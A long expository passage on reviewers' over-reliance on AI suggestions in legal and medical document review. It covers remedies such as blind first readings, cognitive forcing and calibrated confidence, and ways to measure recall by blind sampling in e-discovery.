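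The researchers could not explain why the shading worked. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers happened to be shaded, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing where the answers were. The shading may have helped them keep their place in a long text. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, though the university paid for the study and had a contract that guaranteed its academic freedom.

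Two attorneys judged the summaries of 58 out of 100 complaints ready to publish, and Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints from that group. Their experiment therefore measures how good summaries affect speed. It can't reveal over-reliance, because the students had no bad summaries to accept. It still suggests a screen that highlights passages from the start but hides the model's verdict until the reviewer has reached her own, which few vendors offer as a default. Someone would have to test this design with misleading highlights before a firm could rely on it.

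### High acceptance in medical reviews

Medical researchers have tried giving suggested answers to experienced professionals. Before researchers combine the results of clinical trials, they judge whether each trial's design could have biased its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting. The free software RobotReviewer suggests a "low" or "high/unclear" risk of bias on four such points and highlights the sentences that support each suggestion.

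In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) tested RobotReviewer, a system they had developed, on 41 volunteers, most of whom had completed at least five reviews. Each volunteer assessed two articles with the system's suggestions and two without. Volunteers took 25% less time with suggestions after adjustment for individual differences in speed, though the unadjusted averages differed by only 8% (755 seconds against 824). They left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements (91%) unchanged, but edited or replaced the highlighted text in 38% of cases.

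Soboczenski and colleagues take the edits as a sign that volunteers were engaging with the task and not approving suggestions automatically. They also point out that an assisted assessment still took more than 12 minutes. This is reasonable evidence that volunteers read something, but weaker evidence that they questioned the model's judgement, because a volunteer can delete an irrelevant sentence from the highlights without doubting the judgement above it. The study had no independent right answers, so nobody knows how many of the 301 accepted judgements were wrong. Two volunteers worried that the highlights might make people lazy or that reviewers would read only the suggested text.

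A Norwegian public health institute later used RobotReviewer in two live projects. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, found that six reviewers accepted 83% of the software's judgements and 81% of one another's. They conclude that the software was as accurate as a single reviewer. But the reviewers were told to read the software's assessments, so some of their agreement with it may have been deference. If both reviewers in a pair deferred, they would also agree with each other. The researchers had wanted a comparison group without the software, but neither project leader was interested in one.

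In the Norwegian data, reviewers overturned the software 27 times, and 13 of those were on a single question, whether the people measuring the results knew which treatment each patient had received. Reviewers corrected each other least often on that question. This pattern is more informative than the overall rate, because if people consistently disagree with a model but not with one another, the model has probably misread the question. A supervising lawyer could look for the same pattern by counting overturns separately for each issue in the case. Years of experience made no visible difference to the number of corrections, although six people are too few to settle that.

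### Why a reason can mislead and a quotation can help

Several experiments have found that people find a model's answers more convincing when they come with reasons, even when the answers are wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions of the kind used for admission to US law schools. They chose items on which the model was about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a researcher.

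On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the average. The same happened on the logic questions. Explanations did not have this harmful effect on the book reviews, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who then learned to trust it less.

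A written argument for an answer gives the points in its favour. A reader who finds no gap in the argument has some reason to agree, but she hasn't yet looked for points against the answer. Looking for them takes effort, and the argument makes it feel unnecessary. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer. An account of how the model reasoned doesn't do that. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

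Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were answering factual questions, not reviewing documents, but the finding about sources supports Worledge and colleagues' decision to attach every answer to a passage in the file.

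In the pump case, suppose the model labels an email responsive because "the author discusses a mechanical failure relevant to the dispute". The reviewer can't check that explanation without reading the email. If the model instead quotes "the shaft seal went again on Tuesday", she can find the words, see who wrote them and decide for herself in a few seconds whether the email is responsive.

### What a quotation leaves out

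Suppose the model labels a four-page email thread "not responsive" and quotes two paragraphs about draughty windows in the canteen. The quotation is genuine and supports the label, but on the third page an engineer has added, "By the way, unit 4 is weeping again." The reviewer checks the quotation, finds it word for word in the thread, and moves on without checking whether the rest of the thread contains anything responsive.

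A reviewer can confirm that a document is responsive from one good passage, but must read the whole document to confirm that it isn't. Quotations therefore help reviewers more when the model labels a document responsive than when it labels it non-responsive. The same is true of privilege labels.

Software that retrieves pages before it answers can also miss evidence by failing to retrieve the right page. The Los Angeles assistant worked from four or ten pages out of about 55, so the model could not use a contradictory page that was not among them. Worledge and colleagues say that such failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the system, but 20 cases is a small sample for a rare error. Their check that each quotation appears in the file protects only against invented text.

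Bansal and colleagues tested a partial remedy, in which the software highlighted the best evidence for the model's answer and the best evidence for the alternative. They give the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If only the first sentence is highlighted, a reader could easily stop there. In a pilot study, people shown both kinds of evidence accepted fewer wrong answers than people shown only the evidence for the model's answer. In the main study, one version added the counter-evidence only when the model was unsure. People using it agreed with those doubtful answers less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

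A legal team could ask its model for the passage that comes closest to contradicting each "not responsive" label. In the canteen thread, this might bring up the remark about unit 4. But the check would fail if the model had not recognised the remark as relevant, which is probably why it mislabelled the thread.

### When a person and a model do better together

Accuracy justifies having a reviewer check the model's answers only if the two together do better than the more accurate one would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two generally improved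 results when the person alone was better than the model, and worsened them when the model alone was better.

Several studies that seemed to favour explanations illustrate the problem. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87%. The people had rejected many of its correct answers. A supervisor who measured only the improvement over unaided work would have judged the arrangement a success.

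A little algebra shows why the better partner is hard to beat. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that are right. Suppose the reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong suggestions and a share *w* of the right ones. With only two possible answers,

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This exceeds the model's own accuracy only if

*c* ÷ *w* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

In the default-judgment trial, the assistant was right about 92.6% of the time. To improve on its accuracy, the students had to be more than 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong suggestion as a right one, and they exceeded that ratio by a small margin. They were more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues note that the advantage was not statistically significant. The assistant alone was slightly better on the seventh, matching the request to the claim.

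With a model that is right 98% of the time, the required ratio rises to 49. A reviewer who caught 60% of its errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct answers to improve accuracy. Careless overturning does more harm when the model is better, so a firm that encourages reviewers to disagree more often may reduce accuracy. However, the formula treats all errors as equal. If releasing a privileged memo is far worse than withholding a harmless one, a human check can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy.

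The formula also depends on how the reviewer's errors overlap with the model's. The two can correct each other if they tend to miss different documents, but if both have trouble with the same terse messages, even a careful reviewer will catch few of the model's mistakes. The model's help did the most good in the beer reviews and the logic questions, where people and the model tended to struggle with different items.

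### Deciding before the suggestion appears

The most direct remedy for deference is to have the reviewer record her own answer before the software shows her the model's, whether the model gives only a label or also reasons and quotations. A disagreement is then informative because it comes from two separate readings.

In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019) had five professional teams screen the same 2,472 medical abstracts for a review that had included 42 relevant trials. Each team trained a commercial tool on 300 abstracts. The teams then used a strict form of checking, in which one person screened the remaining abstracts without seeing the tool's predictions and a second person settled any conflict between the first person and the tool.

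The combined method found 78% of the relevant trials, the same share that single screeners found on their own. Across the five teams, the screeners alone missed 32 relevant trials and the combined method missed 31. Second reviewers had to settle 827 conflicts to recover that one trial. The gain was small because the tool found only 14% of the relevant trials. If its misses were unrelated to the screeners' misses, it would have flagged only about four of the 32 trials they overlooked, while a tool that found 90% would have flagged about 29.

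So deciding before seeing the predictions protected these teams from a very poor model that they might otherwise have trusted, but the method can't make a poor model useful. The study had no group that saw predictions before deciding, so it doesn't measure how much over-reliance the method prevented. The second reviewers mostly sided with the human screener, which was sensible here, but with a strong model the same habit would lead them to reject many valid corrections.

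This remedy requires a full human reading of every document, which gives up most of the time that suggestions save. The loss is small for ordinary emails that take seconds to judge, but for a 55-page court file, saving that time could be the main reason for using the software. A team might reserve this remedy for short documents and a sample of long ones, or show highlights first and the model's verdict afterwards.

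### Delays and other ways of forcing thought

Psychologists call a design "cognitive forcing" if it interrupts a quick response and makes the person think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. One design made them choose before they saw the model's suggestion and then let them revise their choice. Another delayed the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked for it.

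Compared with ordinary explanations, these designs reduced over-reliance, though participants still accepted some wrong suggestions. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. The meal task was quick and unrelated to reading, so a law firm can use the idea but can't assume the effect would be the same size in document review.

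In the pump review, a 30-second delay on each of the 13,000 documents above the cut-off would add about 108 hours. Contract reviewers who are paid or judged by output will probably switch to another screen during the delay. Letting reviewers request the suggestion takes less time, because those who are confident don't need to ask for it.

### Making agreement take some work

Many review screens need one click to accept a suggestion but a typed explanation to reject it, which encourages hurried reviewers to accept. A firm can counter this by asking for a short reason when the reviewer agrees, or for a reason either way. To explain why she agrees, the reviewer has to find something in the document that supports the suggested label.

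No experiment described here has compared reviewers who must give a written reason for agreeing with the model against reviewers who need not. Everyone in the British sensitivity study had to comment on every decision, so the effect of commenting is unknown. The RobotReviewer trial suggests that reviewers may accept a justification the software supplies. Its volunteers had to mark text supporting each judgement, but when they were given suggestions, the software had already marked the text, and they left its markings unchanged in 62% of cases. Having an LLM draft the reason defeats the purpose of asking for one in the same way. If a firm asks for reasons, reviewers should have to write their own, without being able to copy the model's wording.

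Typing a reason for each accepted answer takes time, and after a few hundred documents most of the reasons will be stock phrases such as "mentions seal". It makes sense to require reasons only where a wrong acceptance would do real damage, such as releasing a document that involves a lawyer.

### Using confidence to direct attention

Confidence scores help only if they are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers shown with 80% confidence are right. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were badly calibrated and corrected them using separate examples. They then split the 50 beer reviews into two equal groups by confidence, and the lower group contained seven of the model's eight mistakes.

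A reviewer who focused on the half of the answers with lower confidence scores would have had seven chances to correct the model and would have missed only one error in the other half. That error is harder to catch, though, because a high score discourages reviewers from checking the answer. Confidence scores are easy to display, and people who saw them did better than people working alone. However, every group that saw the model's answers also saw its scores, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

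Law firms should ask where an LLM's confidence score comes from. The model can generate "95% confident" as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure means little until someone has compared it with the model's accuracy on documents that people have judged.

### More time, warnings and training

Time pressure should increase over-reliance if divided attention is one of its causes. Giving reviewers more time is a simple remedy, but none of the document studies gave some reviewers more time than others and counted the wrong suggestions they accepted. Nielsen and colleagues set no time limit and speculate that their students took as long as they needed to get good results. They expect that under a tight deadline, highlighting would improve accuracy instead of speed. A firm could use some of the time that quotations save to have reviewers read the rest of the document, especially when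 the label is "not responsive".

Warnings are the easiest remedy to implement but have the least evidence behind them. In Skitka's flight simulator, reminding students to verify did not help, but teaching them about the two kinds of error did. These were cockpit tasks, so the results may not carry over to document review. The default-judgment trial can't show the effect of training because both groups received the same training.

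Practice with feedback looks more promising than a warning. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues learned after every item whether they had been right, and those who saw obvious mistakes seem to have adjusted their trust. Before a review begins, a supervisor could give each reviewer 50 documents with the model's real suggestions, including some that are wrong, and reveal the right answer after each. The set should include quotations that are accurate but incomplete, because reviewers who practise only on absurd errors will learn to catch only those. An experienced lawyer would need perhaps a day to prepare the set. Nobody has yet tested such training on reviewers of legal documents.

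### Unaided batches and the loss of skill

A firm can also switch the suggestions off for an occasional batch. Reviewers then have to search the whole document themselves, which should maintain the habit, and the supervisor can compare their work with and without suggestions to measure over-reliance. Reading will be slower, by about a third if the default-judgment timings are typical. No study cited here has tested whether unaided batches make reviewers more critical of suggestions when they are switched back on.

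The case for having reviewers check the model's suggested answers depends partly on whether people lose skill when they rely on a model. The clearest warning comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced software that points out such growths, the doctors found them in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign the software at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from reading an email, so the result may not apply to document review.

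In law, by contrast, the evidence suggests that using AI does not weaken people's later work without it, at least over a short period. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which participants combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Those who used AI to combine the sources improved that work by 50% to 70%. In a later phase, when nobody could use AI, they still did better than the others. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on what appears to be the same study. The researchers concluded that early use of AI had not reduced the students' understanding of the legal principles.

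A student who starts with a better synthesis of the sources has better material for later work, so her later success may reflect that head start as much as her own skill. The experiment covered one project, while the Polish doctors had used their software for months. It also involved legal analysis, where a good draft can teach the reader something. A contract reviewer who accepts 400 labels a day learns less from each one, and no one has followed such reviewers long enough to find out whether they get worse at reading without the labels.

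## Testing the reviewers and the result by blind sampling

A supervisor who hides labels, slows down the screen or asks for written reasons still has to check whether these measures work in her own review. She needs to know how often the model's suggestions lead reviewers into error, and how many responsive documents the finished review missed. To answer either question, someone has to read a sample of documents without knowing what the model or an earlier reviewer decided.

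### What the overturn rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect is the overturn rate, the share of the model's labels that reviewers change. Suppose a model labels 1,000 documents and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who see the labels correct 40 of the wrong ones, keep the other 60, and wrongly change 27 of the 900 right ones. They have overturned 67 labels (6.7%) and made 87 errors.

A second team also overturns 67 labels, but it corrects only 10 wrong ones and changes 57 right ones to wrong ones. That team ends up with 147 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone. The supervisor sees the same overturn rate for both teams. She could ask an expert to rule on the 67 overturns, but that would miss the wrong labels that reviewers accepted, which are among the 933 documents on which reviewers and model agree.

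High agreement doesn't prove deference either. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe experienced barristers working on a claim of about $1 billion against the former auditors of a failed Irish insurance company. At one stage, four barristers with comparable batches marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of their documents relevant. The researchers concluded that the barrister who marked 100% had developed a much broader idea of relevance than his partners. His overturn rate would have looked the same if he had simply approved whatever the software served.

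### Errors with and without the suggestion

To measure over-reliance, the supervisor also has to know how well reviewers do without the model. Suppose similar reviewers read the same 1,000 documents without seeing the model's labels.

| | 900 documents the model got right | 100 documents the model got wrong | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with suggestions | 27 | 60 | 87 |
| Errors without suggestions | 108 | 25 | 133 |
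| Effect of suggestions | 81 fewer | 35 more | 46 fewer |

The suggestions reduce total errors by 46, so they are worth having. But they also add 35 errors among the documents that the model got wrong, which the total conceals. A measure of over-reliance should therefore cover only those documents:

over-reliance = error rate with the suggestion − error rate without it = 60% − 25% = 35 percentage points.

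This is a net figure, because a wrong suggestion occasionally helps. For instance, the passage it quotes may draw the reviewer's attention to something she would have overlooked. If that happened with five documents, the suggestions must have misled reviewers on 40.

On the documents that the model got right, suggestions cut the error rate from 12% to 3%, a gain of 9 points. The supervisor can combine the two figures to see how accurate the model has to be. If *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, and reviewers behave as before, suggestions reduce total errors as long as

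35*e* < 9(1 − *e*),

which means that the model must be wrong on fewer than about 20% of documents. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, so in a privilege review a firm might reasonably turn the suggestions off even though total errors would rise.

### Withheld suggestions, second readings and planted documents

The most direct way to measure reviewers' error rates with and without suggestions is to have the software withhold suggestions on documents it picks at random, since reviewers or managers may pick easy ones. An expert then judges documents from both groups without seeing the suggestions or the reviewers' decisions. However, reviewers who are used to suggestions may read differently when one is missing, so their unaided error rate may not match that of people who never had help.

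This test takes a lot of expert reading because only documents the model got wrong count. If the model is wrong on 10% of documents, the expert must read about 1,000 documents with suggestions and 1,000 without to get 100 model errors in each group. With the error rates above, she would estimate over-reliance at 35 points, plus or minus 13. If the model is wrong on only 2%, each group contains about 20 model errors, and the margin grows to plus or minus 29 points. A firm with an accurate model will probably have to combine results from several cases to get a reasonably precise estimate.

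A blind second review takes less of the expert's time. One person reads each document with the suggestion, and another reads it without seeing the suggestion or the first person's decision. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the document adds nothing to the difference between their error counts, and the expert needs to rule only on disagreements. In the example, suppose that on the 100 documents the model got wrong, only the aided reader errs on 40, only the unaided reader errs on five, and both err on 20. By ruling on the 45 disagreements, the expert finds that the aided reader made 35 more errors than the unaided reader. To turn that number into a rate, she must also estimate how many suggestions were wrong in total by checking a random sample of the documents on which the readers agreed.

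Any two people disagree a good deal even without a model's suggestions, so the readers should swap roles from batch to batch. In the Irish case, each barrister also read 10% of a partner's documents, and partners agreed on between 56% and 97% of them, depending on the category. The overlap quickly showed when someone's idea of relevance was drifting, but Harbison and colleagues found that it couldn't stop the drift.

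The supervisor can also plant documents with known answers in the queue, which lets her decide how many wrong suggestions to test. An expert settles the answers in advance, preferably for documents the model got wrong in earlier testing, because invented mistakes may be too obvious. Half of the reviewers see the wrong suggestion and half see none. With 50 planted documents and ten reviewers, this gives 250 readings with a wrong suggestion and 250 without, though she learns less from repeated readings of one document than from readings of different ones. The default-judgment trial had much the same design, with settled answers and one group of students working unaided.

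Planted documents have to resemble the rest of the queue, or reviewers will recognise them. They include only model errors that the expert noticed, so reviewers may do better on them than on ordinary documents. The software must keep the test decisions out of the production, the training data and any count that determines when the review stops. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test documents, but not which ones.

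### How a discard-pile test can overstate recall

Even reviewers who rarely defer to the model will miss responsive documents in the discard pile, because those documents are never sent to them. The usual check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the pile and use the number of responsive documents in it to estimate how many the whole pile contains.

Suppose a team produces 12,000 of 100,000 documents, and 9,000 of those are responsive. The 88,000 documents in the discard pile include another 3,000 responsive ones, so the true recall is 9,000 of 12,000 responsive documents, or 75%. A random sample of 2,000 from the discard pile should contain about 68 responsive documents. But the reviewers find only 34, because they know the model rejected every document in the sample and they defer to it whenever they are in doubt.

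| Calculation | Responsive documents found | Responsive documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 9,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Strict reading of the discard sample | 9,000 | 1,496 | 86% |
| Same, with all produced documents counted as responsive | 12,000 | 1,496 | 89% |

The calculation in the last row applies a generous standard to produced documents and a strict one to discarded documents. This shortcut is tempting because the reviewers have already marked the 12,000 documents responsive, so the team sees no need to check them again.

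Harbison and colleagues describe another common method. A team estimates the number of responsive documents before the review starts and stops when it has marked 70% of that number responsive. In the example, a team that correctly estimated 12,000 and then marked 12,000 documents responsive would calculate a recall of 100%, even though 3,000 of those documents are irrelevant and it missed 3,000 responsive ones.

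Elusion is even less informative when a team reports it as a percentage alone. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, imagine a review that rejects every document in a collection of which 1% is responsive. The review finds no responsive documents, yet its elusion is only 1% and 99% of its decisions are correct.

### Evidence from the Irish case

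The barristers' project provides some of the best evidence that these tests can mislead in practice. The team ran elusion tests on a leading commercial TAR tool as its manufacturer recommended, once with the barristers who had done the review and once with a different pair. For six categories of documents, it also estimated recall with a broader test that covered documents the reviewers had found, those they had mislabelled and those they had never read.

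| Category | Broader test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| Average | 57% | 70% | 68.5% |

Elusion tests by the original reviewers gave higher recall in five of the six categories. Harbison and colleagues blame incentives, since the review looks better when testers find fewer responsive documents. They add that the bias may be unconscious. In another category, which was vaguely defined, both elusion tests gave recall of 98% or more, because testers could justify rejecting practically everything in the sample.

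Using other testers did not reliably help. They gave a lower figure than the original reviewers in two of the six categories, and in a category that the broader test did not cover, the original reviewers' figure was 89% and the other testers' was 15%. The other testers still knew they were reading rejected documents, and had their own ideas of relevance.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because no group read the same samples without knowing where they came from. In laboratory studies of review batches, people became more lenient when few of the documents in front of them were relevant, which suggests the opposite. Some of the gaps may also be sampling error. Two of the five researchers developed software that competed with the commercial tool, but this matters less here because the important comparison is between two tests of the same tool.

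### One shuffled sample, judged blind

The remedy is to draw random samples from both sides of the cut-off, shuffle them, and have one expert judge them all without knowing which side each came from. In the example, a sample of 500 produced documents would include about 375 responsive ones, and a sample of 2,000 from the discard pile would include about 68. Scaling up both samples gives 9,000 responsive documents found and 2,992 missed, or 75% recall.

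Blind judging helps even if the expert is too strict. If she recognises only half of the responsive documents in each sample, she will estimate that the review found 4,500 and missed about 1,500, which still gives a recall of 75%. Her strictness cancels out because it halves both numbers. In an ordinary elusion test it halves only the number missed, so the review looks better than it was.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a detailed version of this test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Each party had to run it once the party believed it had found substantially all of its responsive documents. The sample combines documents that the review identified as responsive, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that TAR excluded from human review. A lawyer who knows the requests and the issues judges the sample. This lawyer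 may have worked on the original review, but must not see how anyone coded a document or which group it came from.

Maura Grossman was the court's special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage such disputes. She and Gordon Cormack later adapted the order in their guidance. The sample sizes are as follows.

| Group | Broiler Chicken, TAR used | Broiler Chicken, manual review | Grossman and Cormack's guidance |
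|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 500 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Left unread by TAR | 2,000 | – | 1,600 |
| Removed by keywords | Not sampled | Not sampled | 1,600 |

The last row is an important addition because the Chicago order starts from the documents that remain after keyword culling, so its recall estimate excludes any responsive documents the keywords missed. Grossman and Cormack show how such losses multiply. If the keywords, the model and the reviewers each keep 70% of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole review finds 34%. In their version, the expert also doesn't see the model's score, and the documents appear in random or arbitrary order so that she can't infer a document's group from its position.

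The pump review shows how the Chicago calculation works.

| Group | Size | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 7,500 | 500 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Read and rejected | 7,500 | 500 | 27 | 405 |
| Left unread | 85,000 | 2,000 | 38 | 1,615 |

Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the responsive share of its sample. Recall is then

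6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 405 + 1,615) = 75%.

An elusion test would have left out the 405 documents that reviewers wrongly rejected and put recall at 79%.

The manufacturer would then give the factory a list showing how the expert coded each sampled document, along with copies of the responsive, unprivileged documents that the review had missed. The factory could then judge how important those documents are. Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. If the missed documents are numerous and contain information that is new to the other side, the review continues and the parties may have to repeat the test.

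### How certain the estimate is

Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this, because intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. For the pump review, the interval is roughly 70% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 38 responsive documents in the unread sample, each of which represents more than 42 documents in the pile.

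The interval widens quickly as responsive documents become rarer. Suppose the unread pile is ten times as large, 850,000 documents, but still contains 1,600 responsive ones. A sample of 2,000 would then include about four. If reviewers found four, the pile could plausibly contain from about 460 to 4,350 responsive documents, so recall could be anywhere from 56% to 87%. Reporting only the central estimate of 74% would make the result look more precise than it is.

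Practitioners often try to avoid this problem by sampling about 2,400 documents, which they say gives a margin of error of 2%. Yang and colleagues trace an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 to early elusion tests, where a sample of that size estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points. But 2 percentage points of the pump team's 85,000-document pile is 1,700 documents, more than the total number of responsive documents in it. The actual margin is narrower when elusion is low, but the team can calculate it only after reading the sample. To estimate recall to within 5 percentage points from a simple random sample, a team needs about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the team has to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

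A sample with no responsive documents doesn't prove that the pile has none. Grossman and Cormack calculate that after finding none in 1,600 documents, a team can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 0.23% of the pile is responsive. By that limit, a pile of 850,000 could still contain about 1,950 responsive documents.

Random samples are also a poor way to find one crucial document. A sample of 2,000 from the pump manufacturer's 85,000 unread documents has a 2.4% chance of including the message about Rotterdam. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend searching the discard pile with keywords as well, for kinds of responsive documents that the review has missed. Such a search can reveal a serious gap, but the team can't use it to calculate recall, because the results aren't a random sample.

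### Repeating the test until it passes

Even a fairly drawn sample can mislead if the team gets several attempts. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which a team samples the discard pile and stops the review if the sample contains no responsive documents. Otherwise, the team adds the sample to the training data, reviews more documents and tests again.

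Suppose that 440 documents in an 88,000-document pile, or 0.5%, are responsive. A sample of 500 has about an 8% chance of containing none of them. If the extra reviewing between tests hardly changes the pile, a team that takes five samples has a 35% chance of getting at least one with no responsive documents. Its report might include only that sample, so a requesting party should ask how many tests the team ran and what each one found.

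Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this bias. Before the review, the team draws a random sample and has someone identify the responsive documents in it. The review stops once it has found a preset number of them. If the goal is 80% recall with 95% confidence and the sample contains 50 responsive documents, the review must find 45 of them rather than 40, because a review with lower recall could easily find 40 by chance. With 457 responsive documents in the sample, the team can stop after finding 380, or 83%. The guarantee depends on the decisions on the sample being right.

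### When the expert is wrong

Blind judging removes one source of bias, but the expert's remaining mistakes don't always cancel out. She may overlook a larger share of the responsive documents in the discard pile than among the produced ones, because discarded documents are often short or oddly worded. In the example with 12,000 produced documents, if she recognises 90% of the responsive documents that the team produced but only 60% of those it discarded, estimated recall rises from 75% to 82%.

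Wrongly marking irrelevant documents as responsive lowers the recall estimate, because the discard pile contains far more of them. If the expert makes this mistake on 3% of the irrelevant documents in each sample, she adds about 90 documents to the estimated number found and 2,550 to the estimated number missed, and estimated recall falls to 62%. A careful expert could easily make errors at that rate in a batch of 2,500, so a low recall estimate is a reason to recheck the supposedly missed documents before blaming the model.

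Seniority does little to prevent disagreement. In the Irish case, solicitors who knew the litigation well checked the overlapping documents in five of the reviews, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with one another. Many disagreements were large. When pairs of barristers graded 2,396 documents in one category on a four-point scale, they differed by at least two grades on a fifth of them. Grossman and Cormack suggest having three reviewers vote on each sampled document, but acknowledge that teams rarely do this.

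A recent test of LLM review shows how much results can depend on one expert and a small sample. Keeling and three co-authors at the law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool with an older machine-learning tool, both from the company Relativity, on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. They reported 88% recall for the language model and 64% for the older tool. Cormack and Grossman reanalyse the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found only 73 responsive, so the confidence intervals run from 78% to 94% for the language model and from 52% to 75% for the older tool.

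The two figures also measured different procedures. A document that the older tool selected counted as found only if junior lawyers had also marked it responsive, and those lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. The language model's selections counted without this review.

| | Language model | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as first reported | 88% (no human filter) | 64% (with human filter) |
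| Recall if both have the human filter | 59.5% | 64% |
| Recall if neither has it | 88% | 97% |

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the language model is comparable to the older tool, not superior. But the bottom row makes the older tool look better than it was, because the tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. By the expert's standard, only about 9% of those would be responsive, compared with 29% of the language model's selections. Cormack and Grossman also argue in the paper for their own methods, as they have before. Still, they are right that the 24-point gap is more a measure of whom the junior lawyers agreed with than of the software.

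If a recall estimate depends so much on who judges the sample, a fixed target such as 70% means little unless everyone knows how the team measured it. Grossman and Cormack consider 70% recall, as judged by an independent expert, about the most one careful reader could achieve. If a team instead measures 70% recall against its own reviewers' decisions, an independent expert might put the figure at 70% of 70%, or 49%.

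It is fairer to judge a review by whether it did as well as careful people would have done under the same expert. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, build blind judgements into the review itself so the team can compare its recall with what a full manual review would have achieved. The expert's quirks then affect both sides of the comparison. In the TREC 2016 results, Grossman and colleagues found no sign that disagreements between assessors had changed the ranking of the methods, which supports relying more on comparisons than on absolute scores.

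### Applying the test to LLM review

A language model's fluency is no reason to skip the sampling test. An article in the National Law Review describes suggestions that language models make elaborate statistical validation unnecessary, and raises the question of what validation they do require. The Chicago order applies whether or not a party used TAR, because the samples depend only on how each document was handled. A team using LLM review can therefore sample the documents it marked for production, those that people rejected, and those that the model rejected and no person read.

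Two details need more care than in ordinary TAR. The expert must not see the model's reasons or quotations, since either would reveal its answer. The team must also keep the test documents separate from those it used to improve the instructions.

The team should also decide which labels count as responsive before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever definition makes them look better. The language model in the Redgrave test sorted documents into several grades, and it reached 88% recall only if documents labelled "marginal" or "error" counted as responsive.

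### Having one language model check another

Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) explain in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that a language model may simply confirm its own decisions if it both selects documents and judges the selection. Firms will be tempted to use a model as the expert because it can read a sample of 2,000 documents far more cheaply than a lawyer can.

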